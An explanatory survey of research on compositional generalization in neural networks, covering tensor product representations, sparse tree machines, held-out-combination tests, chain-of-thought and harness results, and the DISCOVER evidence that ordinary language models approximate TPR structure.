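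The tasks may explain this. Every sentence in them comes from an artificial grammar and has exactly one correct tree, so a lasting blend could only add error. A fairer test would need a task like French liaison, where a blend may be part of the right answer. The design would also have to change, because it blends whole trees and operations. Its role vectors are all at right angles, so all positions are equally dissimilar, and it never learns a role halfway between two positions.

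### The cost of empty positions

The original machine reserves space for every position a tree could have, whether or not anything is there. A binary tree can have twice as many positions at each level as at the one above, so a tree of depth D needs:

2^(D+1) − 1 roles

For depth 10, this comes to 2,047 roles. For the role vectors to all be at right angles to each other, each must have 2,047 numbers. If each filler has 64 numbers, the encoding of one tree has 2,047 × 64 = 131,008 numbers. Two more levels bring the total to 524,224. The tree for the sentence about the crocodile has only 22 labeled nodes, so about 99 percent of the space in a depth-10 encoding would go unused.

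Larger encodings also require a larger network. Before the Transformer layer can read a tree, a matrix has to compress the tree's encoding to a few dozen numbers. Compressing 131,008 numbers to 64 takes about 8.4 million weights, and Soulos, Hu and colleagues report that this matrix contains most of the network's weights.

The 2024 sparse version, by Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, stores only the filled positions. It pairs each filler vector with a whole number that identifies its position, and they call the result a Sparse Coordinate Tree. The crocodile sentence has 22 filled positions, so with 64 numbers per filler it needs 22 × 64 = 1,408 numbers for the fillers and 22 more for the positions.

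The tree operations then become shifts of binary digits. One way to number the positions is to write each path backward, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and put a 1 in front. "Un" is then at 10, "lock" at 101 and "able" at 111, and the top of the tree is at 1. To take the right part, the machine keeps the entries below the top whose numbers end in 1 and deletes that last digit, which moves "lock" to 10 and "able" to 11. To take the left part of the result, it keeps the entry ending in 0 and deletes the 0, which moves "lock" to 1, the top. This requires no large matrix, and the machine can still blend trees by adding the weighted fillers of entries with the same number. But a blend fills every position that any of its trees fills, so the savings are smaller while the machine still gives weight to several options.

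Soulos, Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that these position numbers don't represent any similarity between roles, as other TPRs can, though the roles in the original tree machine had no similarity either.

The original machine accepted only trees, so they also extended it to ordinary sequences. They tested it on four datasets: the sentences in active and logical form, a set of program translations, SCAN and GeoQuery. In SCAN, a network must turn instructions such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. GeoQuery consists of a few hundred questions about American geography, each paired with a database query.

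The sparse machine could still generalize to deeper sentence trees, but it failed on MCD, the hardest split of the SCAN data. In MCD, the training and test examples use the same words about equally often but combine them as differently as possible, so it tests compositional generalization more directly than new adjectives do. The machine also did badly on GeoQuery, a small dataset with the irregularities of real questions. The machine's main scores are the best of five training runs, and the averages were much lower, so it was still unstable, like the first version.

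### Is the machine a hybrid?

Thomm and colleagues describe the tree machine as a hybrid of a neural controller and a symbolic manipulator. Smolensky and colleagues defined neurocompositional computing partly in opposition to hybrids, so if Thomm and colleagues are right, the tree machine fits that definition poorly. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues reply that their system is unified, because its tree operations are vector arithmetic and leave a fully neural path from input to output.

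The reply is right that the systems learn differently. Thomm and colleagues themselves point out that hybrids with ordinary symbolic operations must search for a correct sequence of steps or learn by trial and error, because the error signal can't pass back through the symbolic part. The tree machine avoids this problem, and the failure of its discrete variants shows how much that matters.

But the system is still an interpreter, even though an error signal can pass through it. People designed its three operations, and training changes only how the system uses them. Once the weights have settled on single choices, a programmer could replace the vectors in memory with ordinary Lisp trees and the operations with ordinary Lisp functions, and get essentially the same answers, as long as the controller still received its summaries. Smolensky and colleagues require a single encoding to be both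 compositional and continuous, and by that test the trained system looks more like a hybrid than its designers suggest.

The label matters less than the practical worry that symbolic systems are rigid and hard to scale. Tree reversal shows that the tree machine has some of this rigidity, since its three fixed operations can do some tasks in very few steps but need very many for others. Soulos, Hu and colleagues had suggested adding more powerful operations that combine several steps, such as inserting a phrase into the middle of a tree. That would help with particular tasks, but someone would still have to choose the operations.

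### Work since 2024

No direct successor to the sparse tree machine seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Soulos's newest papers in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, date from 2024, though the index may be incomplete. One of them, written with three of the researchers behind the reversal test, is about recurrent Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. According to the paper's title, these models give up parallel processing to generalize better to longer inputs.

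*Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) describes a related system, a version of Lisp that runs entirely on vectors of a fixed size, so nesting does not make the encoding grow. It binds vectors by circular convolution, which compresses the tensor product by adding up cells of the grid along wrapped diagonals. In the earlier example, "lock" in the left role had the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6), and circular convolution reduces these to 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0. Because of this compression, unbinding returns only an approximation of the filler, and the system has to look up the closest known vector in a table. This Lisp solves the storage problem differently from the sparse tree machine, by accepting some noise, but the paper doesn't address how a network could learn which operations to use.

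The most impressive progress on learning the steps comes from networks without TPRs. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained a controller with a fixed set of internal states to add and multiply. After training on very small datasets, it made no errors on numbers thousands of times longer than those in its examples. When people add on paper, they apply the same rule to every column, carrying a digit if necessary, however many columns there are. A controller that learns such a rule and reuses it at every step can handle numbers of any length, whereas the tree machine failed to reverse larger trees.

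*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extends the approach with a controller that learned to run other programs in addition to arithmetic. The controller reads an input and a description of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, and simulates the machine on that input.

These controllers had much more help in training than the tree machine, which learned only from pairs of input and output trees. They learned from step-by-step records of an expert program at work, though not from its internal states. The results show that gradual training can find an exact and general procedure when the data include the intermediate steps. They don't show whether a network could find such a procedure from input-output pairs alone, which is the harder problem that blending was meant to solve.

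Another obstacle is getting structures out of ordinary text. Soulos, Hu and colleagues said their machine's main limitation was that it needed tree-shaped input. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (2026) addresses a version of this problem for language models by training an encoder to extract information from a model's internal states as it reads an arithmetic question. With three-digit numbers and little training data, a Transformer encoder averaged 93.1 percent accuracy, compared with 53.6 percent for a linear one. Arithmetic questions have much simpler structures than sentences, but the gap suggests that the information is spread over several tokens and takes some processing to collect.

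In 2023, Soulos, Hu and colleagues hoped that their design would eventually scale to language modeling, but their published tests covered only small, specialized tasks. By 2026, Soulos and Smolensky were working with McCoy and colleagues to find out whether standard networks, including large language models, develop TPRs without anyone building them in.

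## How well do today's large models handle new combinations?

Smolensky and colleagues judged in 2022 that first-generation networks, including ordinary Transformers, were not enough for general higher cognition. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted it.

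Nobody had proved the conjecture, so the proof as a whole was a new combination of steps. It is also written in code and is far longer than the 55-command Lisp program that Smolensky and colleagues had highlighted. Their judgment was wrong if it meant that no system built on Transformers could do advanced mathematics.

They can reply that they were judging networks alone, and that Claude had help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Lean checker also supplied structure from outside the network. Many other systems write out intermediate steps or run programs, which keeps the parts of a problem separate in text or code instead of in the network's vectors.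 On this view, the whole system satisfies the Compositionality Principle even if the network does so only weakly.

But Claude also had to produce text and code that combined familiar elements correctly. We can't tell from the proof how much of that ability came from the network alone, so we need tests that control what a network has seen and what help it gets.

### A hedgehog in a new role

In a held-out-combination test, researchers leave certain combinations of familiar parts out of the training data and then test the network on them. A standard example is COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020. The network learns to translate English sentences into logical formulas that show who did what to whom. During training, the noun "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". In the test it appears as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other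 nouns appear in both positions during training, so the network has the evidence to learn that a noun means the same in either position.

A second test set contains new sentences but no new combinations, which helps separate failures of composition from ordinary errors. Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96 to 99 percent on these sentences, but only 16 to 35 percent on the held-out combinations.

This design doesn't work for a large language model, which has probably read about hedgehogs as objects before being tested on COGS. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023) points out that a pretrained model also already treats "run" and "jump" as the same kind of word, while a new network must learn this from the test's own training data. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that replacing the key words with ones absent from pretraining drastically reduced the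 accuracy of pretrained models, but caused no such drop in networks trained from scratch. Some of the pretrained models' success therefore came from earlier exposure, although unfamiliar words might also confuse them for reasons unrelated to composition.

Having the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because tracing one fact through a vast collection of text is often impractical. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) instead inserted invented facts into the training text and controlled how often each appeared. Researchers could use the same method to keep chosen combinations out of the training text, but only if they can afford to pretrain a model.

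In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) test finished models with questions that require combining several historical dates, for example by putting events in order. They count a wrong answer to the full question as a failure of composition only if the model gives each fact consistently when they rephrase the question for it, and answers each sub-question correctly. They can't guarantee that the full question is new to the model, but a memorized answer would only make the model look better.

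On questions that combined two facts, results varied widely among models that were about equally accurate on the individual facts. Qwen3-8B made no errors on 17 questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed on 9 of 19. When questions combined six facts, all four models with enough usable questions failed at least two-thirds of the time. These samples are small, and the models had only 7 to 13 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

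### Why writing out the steps helps

When Yu and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, the failure rate fell to between a fifth and a third of its earlier level. The models evidently could combine many of the facts that they failed to combine when answering directly.

One reason is that a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. To answer a two-step question directly, it must finish the first step early enough for later layers to use the result. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found this problem in a network tested on a rule that had not appeared in two-step questions during training. The network could retrieve the rule, but too late to use it for the second step. A network that ran the same layers repeatedly did better because it could use the result on its next pass. Writing out the steps gives an ordinary Transformer a similar opportunity, since each new word starts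 another pass through all the layers.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, worked out what this can achieve in theory. Suppose a network has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German, but has never seen English paired with German. It can still translate an English sentence into German if it writes down the French first. Liang and colleagues proved that:

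error on the whole task ≤ C × k × (error on step 1 + … + error on step T)

Here *k* is the number of tokens in each step, *T* is the number of steps, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *T*. The main idea is that if the final answer is wrong, there must be a first wrong step, and everything before it was correct. The network therefore made that first mistake on the kind of input it had trained on, even though the whole task was new.

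The bound also shows the limits of writing out steps. If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps cannot exceed 20 percent. With 200 steps and independent errors, it is about 87 percent. A proof checker changes this calculation because the model can retry the steps that fail the check.

In experiments on artificial tasks and school mathematics, Liang and colleagues found that networks trained with written steps could handle longer chains than those in their training data, while networks trained without them failed. Each step had to state the current intermediate result. This supports the reply on behalf of the 2022 diagnosis, since the text serves as a memory that keeps the parts distinct. But the only component that learns is an ordinary Transformer, and it needs no role vectors to do so.

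### Does scale alone produce it?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether larger networks and more data are enough to handle new combinations. They built artificial tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set, trained plain networks on some combinations, and tested them on others. Doubling the set from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960, so memorizing every combination soon becomes impractical.

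Redhardt and colleagues found that the networks generalized better with more training tasks and units, and that the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They also proved that, for a given accuracy, a suitable network exists whose size grows only in proportion to the number of modules, so doubling the modules would require at most about twice as many units.

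This undermines the claim that a network needs built-in roles to generalize compositionally. But scale alone was not enough. The training tasks also had to cover the space of combinations sufficiently, which meant that every module had to appear and no group of modules could appear only in isolation from the rest. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so it is uncertain how well ordinary text meets this condition for language or reasoning.

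The type of combination also matters. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) argues that tests such as SCAN and COGS are too easy because the parts interact very little and the input already specifies what to do. In the paper's test, a network sees two six-by-six boards of digits and must find a sequence of moves that turns one into the other. Each move shifts or swaps rows or columns, or rotates a small block, so one move can partly undo another.

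Qi and colleagues trained seven Transformers on 30 million examples. The largest, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6 percent of ordinary new boards, but only 55.3 percent of boards chosen for their tricky interactions and 15.8 percent of the hardest. The gap appeared even when solutions were no longer than those in training. It almost disappeared when they limited the interactions or supplied every move except the last. Larger networks did much better than the smallest, which solved only 16.1 percent of the tricky boards. But all seven are far too small to show whether the problem would persist in a large language model.

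Studies of post-training also suggest that the choice of examples matters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that rewarding correct final answers worked better on new combinations than training a model to imitate given answers, and that imitation made the model rely too heavily on common combinations. In contrast, Ma and Anand (2026) concluded in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* that such rewards preserve the ability without extending it to deeper combinations. In their tests of program writing, a handful of examples with no shortcut helped more than a set ten times as large whose examples allowed one. Yu and colleagues' results fit both findings. Rewards for correct answers reduced failures on questions combining four facts by 45 to 62 percentage points, but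 the improvement carried over only weakly to depths missing from training.

### Practice at combining

If the choice of examples matters so much, training could consist of practice in combining things, as in the meta-learning mentioned earlier. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried this in a 2023 *Nature* paper and presented the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained a standard Transformer on a long series of small invented languages. In one language, *dax* might mean RED, *wif* might mean BLUE, and a third word placed between them might reverse their order, giving BLUE RED. The network saw some phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new ones without any change to its weights. Its accuracy was close to people's, and it made some of the same mistakes.

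Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained the network again, and it got 95.2 percent of the new phrases right. But they found that 178 of the 200 test languages used combinations of three rule types that had already appeared together in training, so the test mostly required the network to attach new words to familiar patterns.

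So Willkomm and colleagues wrote harder tests within the range of the training data. One language had a word that reversed the order of its two neighbors and another word that kept their order. The training examples used both words, alone and together, and the network reproduced every example correctly. But it failed on every phrase that used the reversing word, then the order-keeping word, then the reversing word again. When they split each phrase into an inner and an outer part and tested them separately, the network got both right 98.8 percent of the time. On the full phrases, it usually answered as if all three words were the reversing word.

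This is close to the failure Fodor and Pylyshyn described, because the network could do each part but not the whole. It also agrees with a result in spatial reasoning. *Compositional–ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied Lake and Baroni's method to grid puzzles. Willkomm and colleagues report that removing two-step examples from training on these puzzles reduced accuracy on three-step combinations from 87 to 21 percent.

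The failure doesn't show that people would do better, since nobody has tested them on the same three-word chains. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that a system with human-like compositionality should avoid unsystematic errors altogether, but Lake and Baroni's participants made errors too. We also can't infer much about a large language model from a small network trained only on invented languages. Willkomm and colleagues did establish that a model can score high on new examples and still fail completely on a particular combination, even one made of parts it has practiced.

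### A program around the model

In July 2026, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT argued that the missing generalization could come from a model's harness, the program that selects the model's input text and carries out its instructions. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) developed and tested this argument in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. Most harnesses add every action and result to one growing text, so on a long task the input eventually becomes unlike anything in the model's training. Their preferred harness, the Recursive Language Model, stores the long text outside the model. The main model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers.

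Suppose the task is to count the questions about places in a list of thousands. On a short list, the main model can learn to write a loop that sends small batches to copies of the model for labeling and adds up the results. The same loop works on a list eight times as long. Each copy still sees only a small batch, so every call is familiar even though the whole task is new.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. When a model used the recursive harness, which runs extra copies of the model, its performance on the long tasks rose along with its performance on the short ones. The gains on long tasks were much smaller when the model worked alone. A strategy for ranking documents by writing style also carried over to ranking mathematics problems. For tasks that code alone could solve, a simpler harness without the extra copies was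 often good enough.

They then tried eight harder benchmarks that did not share an obvious strategy with the training tasks. The table gives average scores for two models.

| Setup | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Harness, rewards on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Harness, rewards on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
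| Harness, imitation of synthetic solutions | – | 58.5 |

The harness greatly helped the stronger model but initially made the weaker one worse. A program for dividing up problems only helps a model that can already divide them. The best result also depended on outside knowledge of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 examined separate examples from each benchmark, found a way to solve them, and designed synthetic tasks that required the same method. The trained model then imitated worked solutions to those tasks rather than discovering the methods itself.

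Another experiment measured how well the trained model could combine what it had learned. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that it solved 97.5 percent of the time and gave them to it in series of four, with each answer unlocking the next task. If success on each task were independent, the model should have finished about 90 percent of the series (0.975⁴). It finished 55.2 percent. Training it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system raised this to 77.5 percent, whereas merely suggesting that approach lowered it to 47.2 percent.

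Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, examined whether this training could lead a model to apply a learned strategy where it doesn't belong. The trained model did not choose the wrong way of combining results more often than the untrained one.

Zhang and colleagues call these harnesses neurosymbolic. They combine an exact, discrete loop with neural labeling, which makes them hybrids of the kind that Smolensky and colleagues reject. The harnesses' success supports the Compositionality Principle, because performance improves when parts are processed separately and the results combined. It does not support the further claim that one encoding must be both compositional and continuous.

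### What still goes wrong

The failures that remain in large models are less basic than confusing a subject with an object. For example, a model can become less accurate when a prompt contains several unrelated problems. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected difficult science questions that each model had answered correctly three times out of three. When they gave Claude Opus 5 ten of these questions at once, its accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points.

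The models were reasoning less about each question. In a typical case, reasoning per question was proportional to *n*^(−0.54), where *n* is the number of questions. With ten questions, each gets about 29 percent of the reasoning it would get alone. The losses were largest on questions that need long reasoning. Li and colleagues largely avoided them by putting such questions in smaller groups, so the cause looks more like poor allocation of effort than an inability to combine parts.

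Redefining familiar symbols causes a different kind of failure. Researchers swapped the meanings of symbols such as + and − in computer programs, stated the new rules, and asked 11 models to work out what the programs would do. According to CosmicAI's *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning"*, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was reliable, and even it failed on programs with nested loops and other complicated structure. The task requires a model to use a symbol in a new role instead of the one it learned in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

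The clearest progress since 2022 is in long, exact work with symbols, where Transformer-based systems now succeed at a scale the early TPR networks never approached. Pretrained models also do best on the older tests with short sentences, though earlier exposure inflates their scores. Models still fail when they must link long chains of facts without writing out the steps, do several tasks in a row that they can solve separately, or use familiar symbols with new meanings. Most of the evidence for these failures comes from models well behind the best of late 2026, so it is too weak to show that the largest Transformers lack compositional generalization. Successes that relied on checkers and harnesses also don't show that the networks can generalize this way on their own.

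## Do ordinary language models already contain the missing structure?

You can't tell from a network's answers whether it has compositional encodings, because it can succeed or fail for many other reasons. McCoy and colleagues examined the vectors instead, and reported in August 2026 that several kinds of ordinary network, including seven large language models, develop close approximations to TPRs without being designed to. This is evidence against the diagnosis in the 2022 proposal, which two of the four researchers, McCoy and Smolensky, had also worked on.

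The 2022 article already hinted at this result. Smolensky and colleagues described a standard network that turned commands such as "jump twice" into actions. After training on many kinds of commands, the network handled new ones well, and a TPR matched its encodings very closely.

### Replacing vectors with a formula

The method, called DISCOVER, is easiest to follow in a small network. McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU, a close relative of the LSTM, to reverse lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the list and compresses it into a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, receives only that vector and writes the answer. The trained network reversed every test list correctly, so the vector must record which letters are in the list and where. DISCOVER tests whether it records them as a TPR:

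1. The researcher chooses a role scheme, which is a guess about the positions the network distinguishes.
2. A training procedure fits the general TPR formula to the encoder's vectors. It adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the vector b until the formula's output for each list is as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. For new lists, the researcher gives the decoder the formula's vectors in place of the encoder's.
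4. The score is the percentage of lists for which the decoder still writes the whole answer correctly.

McCoy and colleagues tried five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from the end | 6 |
| Both directions | second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbors | between Q and Z | 729 |
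| Bag of words | present | 1 |

The formula could replace the encoder almost perfectly when positions were counted in both directions, scoring at least 99.98 percent on each of ten separately trained networks. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, but counting only from the left did badly, which makes sense because the network has to start its answer with the last letter.

A good score is informative because a TPR can produce only a narrow range of encodings. With left-to-right roles, for example, every TPR must obey this equation:

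code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z)

The terms for Q and S cancel, which leaves V, M and Z in the right positions. The design of a GRU doesn't require its vectors to behave this way. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tried such sums on the vectors of small recurrent networks. The result was closest to the vector for the correct list 99.2 percent of the time.

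### Ruling out easier explanations

McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. A standard Transformer can give each letter its own vector and never has to combine them, so one of the four was a "bottleneck" Transformer, whose decoder can read only one of the encoder's vectors. The two-directional roles averaged above 99 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3 percent in the other, the bottleneck Transformer that reversed lists.

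The good fits don't seem to come simply from having enough adjustable numbers to fit anything, because the neighbor scheme, with 729 roles, always did worse than the two-directional scheme, with 21. The bag-of-words scheme, which records the letters but not their order, failed on all three tasks. It did much better when the researchers trained the same kinds of network to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. DISCOVER therefore doesn't make every network appear to need positions.

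A high score still doesn't identify the exact roles a network uses. A network that encodes only position from the left would also fit the two-directional scheme, because the fit could ignore position from the right. DISCOVER also can't distinguish a full TPR from compressed versions of it.

### What a period stores

A language model has a vector for every token in every layer, so McCoy and colleagues had to choose which to analyze. They began with the period at the end of a sentence because it is the earliest token that can receive information from the entire sentence. They trained separate decoders for seven models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, to reconstruct the words before a period from the period's vector.

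The decoders reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. They usually got more than 85 percent of noun lists right, and more than half of a set of complicated sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure. The period vectors therefore contain a great deal of information about which words came before and in what order.

When the researchers replaced the period vectors with fitted TPRs, the decoders still reconstructed every simple sentence and did about as well on the lists as before. Because no list repeated a word, a scheme that defined each word's role by the word before it fully determined the order. That scheme had 301 roles, but it still did substantially worse than the two-directional scheme, which had 12.

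The decoder reconstructed 71 percent of the complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors and 96 percent from the TPR versions that replaced them, although it had trained only on the real vectors.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have a TPR structure but realize it imperfectly. Suppose one direction in the vectors encodes "runner" as the subject, and four sentences with this subject have the values 2.6, 3.3, 2.9 and 3.2 in that direction. The fitted formula would use their average, about 3.0, for each sentence. A decoder that had learned to detect values around 3 would decode the formula's vectors more easily than the real ones. The researchers call their view limitivism because it treats a symbol system as a limit that networks approach without reaching.

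However, the formula starts from the correct words and positions, an advantage the language model lacks, so it can restore a word that has partly faded from the real vector. The variation around 3.0 might not be an error either. A language model uses a period's vector to help predict what comes next, and information for that purpose could act as noise for a decoder that recovers only the previous words. The vector might then contain an accurate TPR plus other information.

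Zhang and McCoy measured R², the share of the variation in a set of vectors that the fitted TPR accounts for. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", R² was above 0.90 in three models designed to produce one vector for a whole text, but only above 0.60 in three language models. The TPR therefore left up to 40 percent of the variation in the language models' period vectors unexplained. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because those vectors were not trained specifically to represent sentences.

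### Word order or grammar?

Surprisingly, roles based on word order also fitted the period vectors of the complicated sentences much better than roles based on grammar, such as "adjective describing the object". McCoy and colleagues suspected this was because their decoders wrote the words out in order. They trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical structure, but roles based on word order still fitted best.

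This limits how far the period results address the 2022 diagnosis. Smolensky and colleagues criticized convolutional networks for having only spatial roles, and position in a sequence of words is also a kind of spatial role. For instance, word-order roles alone cannot distinguish the two readings of "unlockable". A period vector could be highly compositional and still lack the nested structure that linguists describe.

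But a period is only one token, and a language model may store grammatical information elsewhere. Also, the decoders for the periods were new networks, so their success doesn't show that the language models themselves use this structure.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

To address both problems, McCoy and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20b while it did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the model's vectors in every layer for the part of each prompt that varied, then let the model write its own answer. This took over 3,000 hours on graphics processors, so they studied only one model.

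The best role scheme assumed that each token's vector encodes that token and all earlier ones. Each role specifies two positions, that of the encoded token and that of the token whose vector contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the verb", while the vector for "poet" contains it in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun".

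With these roles, GPT-OSS's average accuracy was very close to normal on every task. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse, so the vectors seem to combine several pieces of information.

The winning scheme had more roles than the word-order scheme in five of the six tasks, which might have helped it. In the syllogism task, though, it won with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956). Its margin was small in the three language tasks, but when the researchers edited parts of the vectors in two of them, the effects depended more on grammatical position than on word order.

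A role such as "subject noun, as seen from the verb" closely resembles a label on an arrow in an attention layer's graph. In 2022, Smolensky and colleagues objected that this graph disappears once the layer has used it, but the vectors in GPT-OSS appear to preserve something similar. DISCOVER doesn't explain how the model builds these vectors, because the researchers worked out the positions themselves and supplied them to the formula.

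### Shared fillers or separate labels?

A good fit by DISCOVER doesn't show that a network's vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object share a part, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would require. McCoy and colleagues gave a network a random vector for every pairing of letter and position, so that its vectors had no shared parts, and DISCOVER still fitted it well.

The two cases differ when some pairings are missing from the data used for fitting. If the network combines a filler with a role, the formula can predict the vector for C in third position from the vectors for C in other positions and for other letters in third position. If the vectors are unrelated, the other pairings provide no basis for a prediction. As expected, DISCOVER failed completely on the missing pairings in the network with random vectors, but succeeded on a network built as a TPR.

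They then withheld pairings in this way for the ordinary networks. For comparison, they calculated how often a formula could succeed by placing all the familiar pairings correctly and distributing the leftover items at random. With *n* withheld pairings, the chance is:

1/n! = 1/(1 × 2 × … × n)

With four, this is 1 in 24, or about 4 percent. DISCOVER did much better than chance for nearly all the small networks, for the period vectors in all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the small standard Transformer that alternated letters from the two ends of a list.

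In arithmetic, a preliminary test with two withheld pairings gave 43 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance. One possible reason is that withholding three of the ten digits from a position leaves few examples to learn from. Another is that GPT-OSS represents a number differently depending on its place in the calculation. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence of shared fillers is weakest for arithmetic.

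The test also required a modified form of DISCOVER. An ordinary fit to the period vectors of three language models scored zero on examples with five withheld pairings. Adding a penalty that favored fewer dimensions raised the scores to 86–90 percent. The penalty can't have created the pattern by itself, since the same procedure failed on the network with random vectors. But the ordinary fit's failure shows that even an explicit TPR can learn every pairing separately if nothing discourages it.

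### Pieces on an Othello board

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found related structure in a Transformer trained on the board game Othello. The model had learned to predict legal moves from the written records of 20 million games, without receiving a picture or description of the board. Earlier researchers had found that its vectors nevertheless contain the state of all 64 squares, each of which is empty or occupied by either the current player or the opponent.

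Linear probes, the simple classifiers usually used to read the board from a vector, need a separate direction for each combination of square and state, or 64 × 3 = 192 directions. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe with one vector per square and one per state, using the squares as roles and the states as fillers. It also read the board with 99 percent accuracy, but had 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. A standard compression of the linear probes to about the same size was 85 percent accurate, so the saving depends on how squares and states combine.

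The square vectors also partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60 percent of each square's nearest neighbors in the vector space were neighbors on the board. The distances in rows and columns between two squares explained 54 percent of the variation in the similarity of their vectors. That share fell to 24 percent when the researchers replaced the model's vectors with random codes for the same boards, so the probe's design and the typical arrangement of pieces account for only part of the pattern.

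To test whether the model uses this information, Lee and colleagues then edited its vectors to change what was on a square. The model predicted the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors, even after several changes at once, though the researchers tried a range of edit strengths for each test position. Edits based on the ordinary linear probes worked just as well. The results therefore show that the model uses its record of the board, but they aren't evidence that the record is a TPR rather than 192 separate directions.

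Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself represents the board as a TPR. Their probe reads information out of a vector, whereas DISCOVER reconstructs the whole vector, which is a harder test of how the vector is organized.

### Good representations, poor generalization

If ordinary networks form compositional vectors, it is puzzling that they often do so badly on new combinations, as Kim and Linzen's networks did with words like "hedgehog". Linzen and his colleagues on the DISCOVER study propose an explanation based on word2vec, a 2013 system that learns a vector for each word from the words around it.

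In a famous example, word2vec's vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to its vector for "queen". Later researchers questioned how well such sums work, but even if they worked perfectly, word2vec would still be only a table with one entry per word. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, the table would have no useful entry for it. Similarly, a network might develop compositional vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

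The withheld-pairing results are compatible with this idea, because the researchers withheld the pairings from DISCOVER, not from the networks. A language model trained on text in which "doctor" appears as both subject and object may have learned well-organized vectors for both roles. Its success doesn't show how it would handle a noun that appeared only as a subject in its training text.

But most networks aren't tables. A Transformer calculates the vector for a word in a new position with the same weights it uses for other words. In the digit-copying experiment, for example, ordinary Transformers lost little accuracy on digits in new positions, for which a table of digit-position pairs would have had no trained entries. So the word2vec explanation can't hold for every network, though it could be right about some.

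Researchers could test this directly by training the network itself without "hedgehog" as an object. They would fit a TPR to the combinations the network had seen, use it to predict the missing vector, and give that vector to the rest of the network. If the network then answered correctly, the problem would be the vector it normally produces; if it still failed, the problem would be how it processes the vector. McCoy and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

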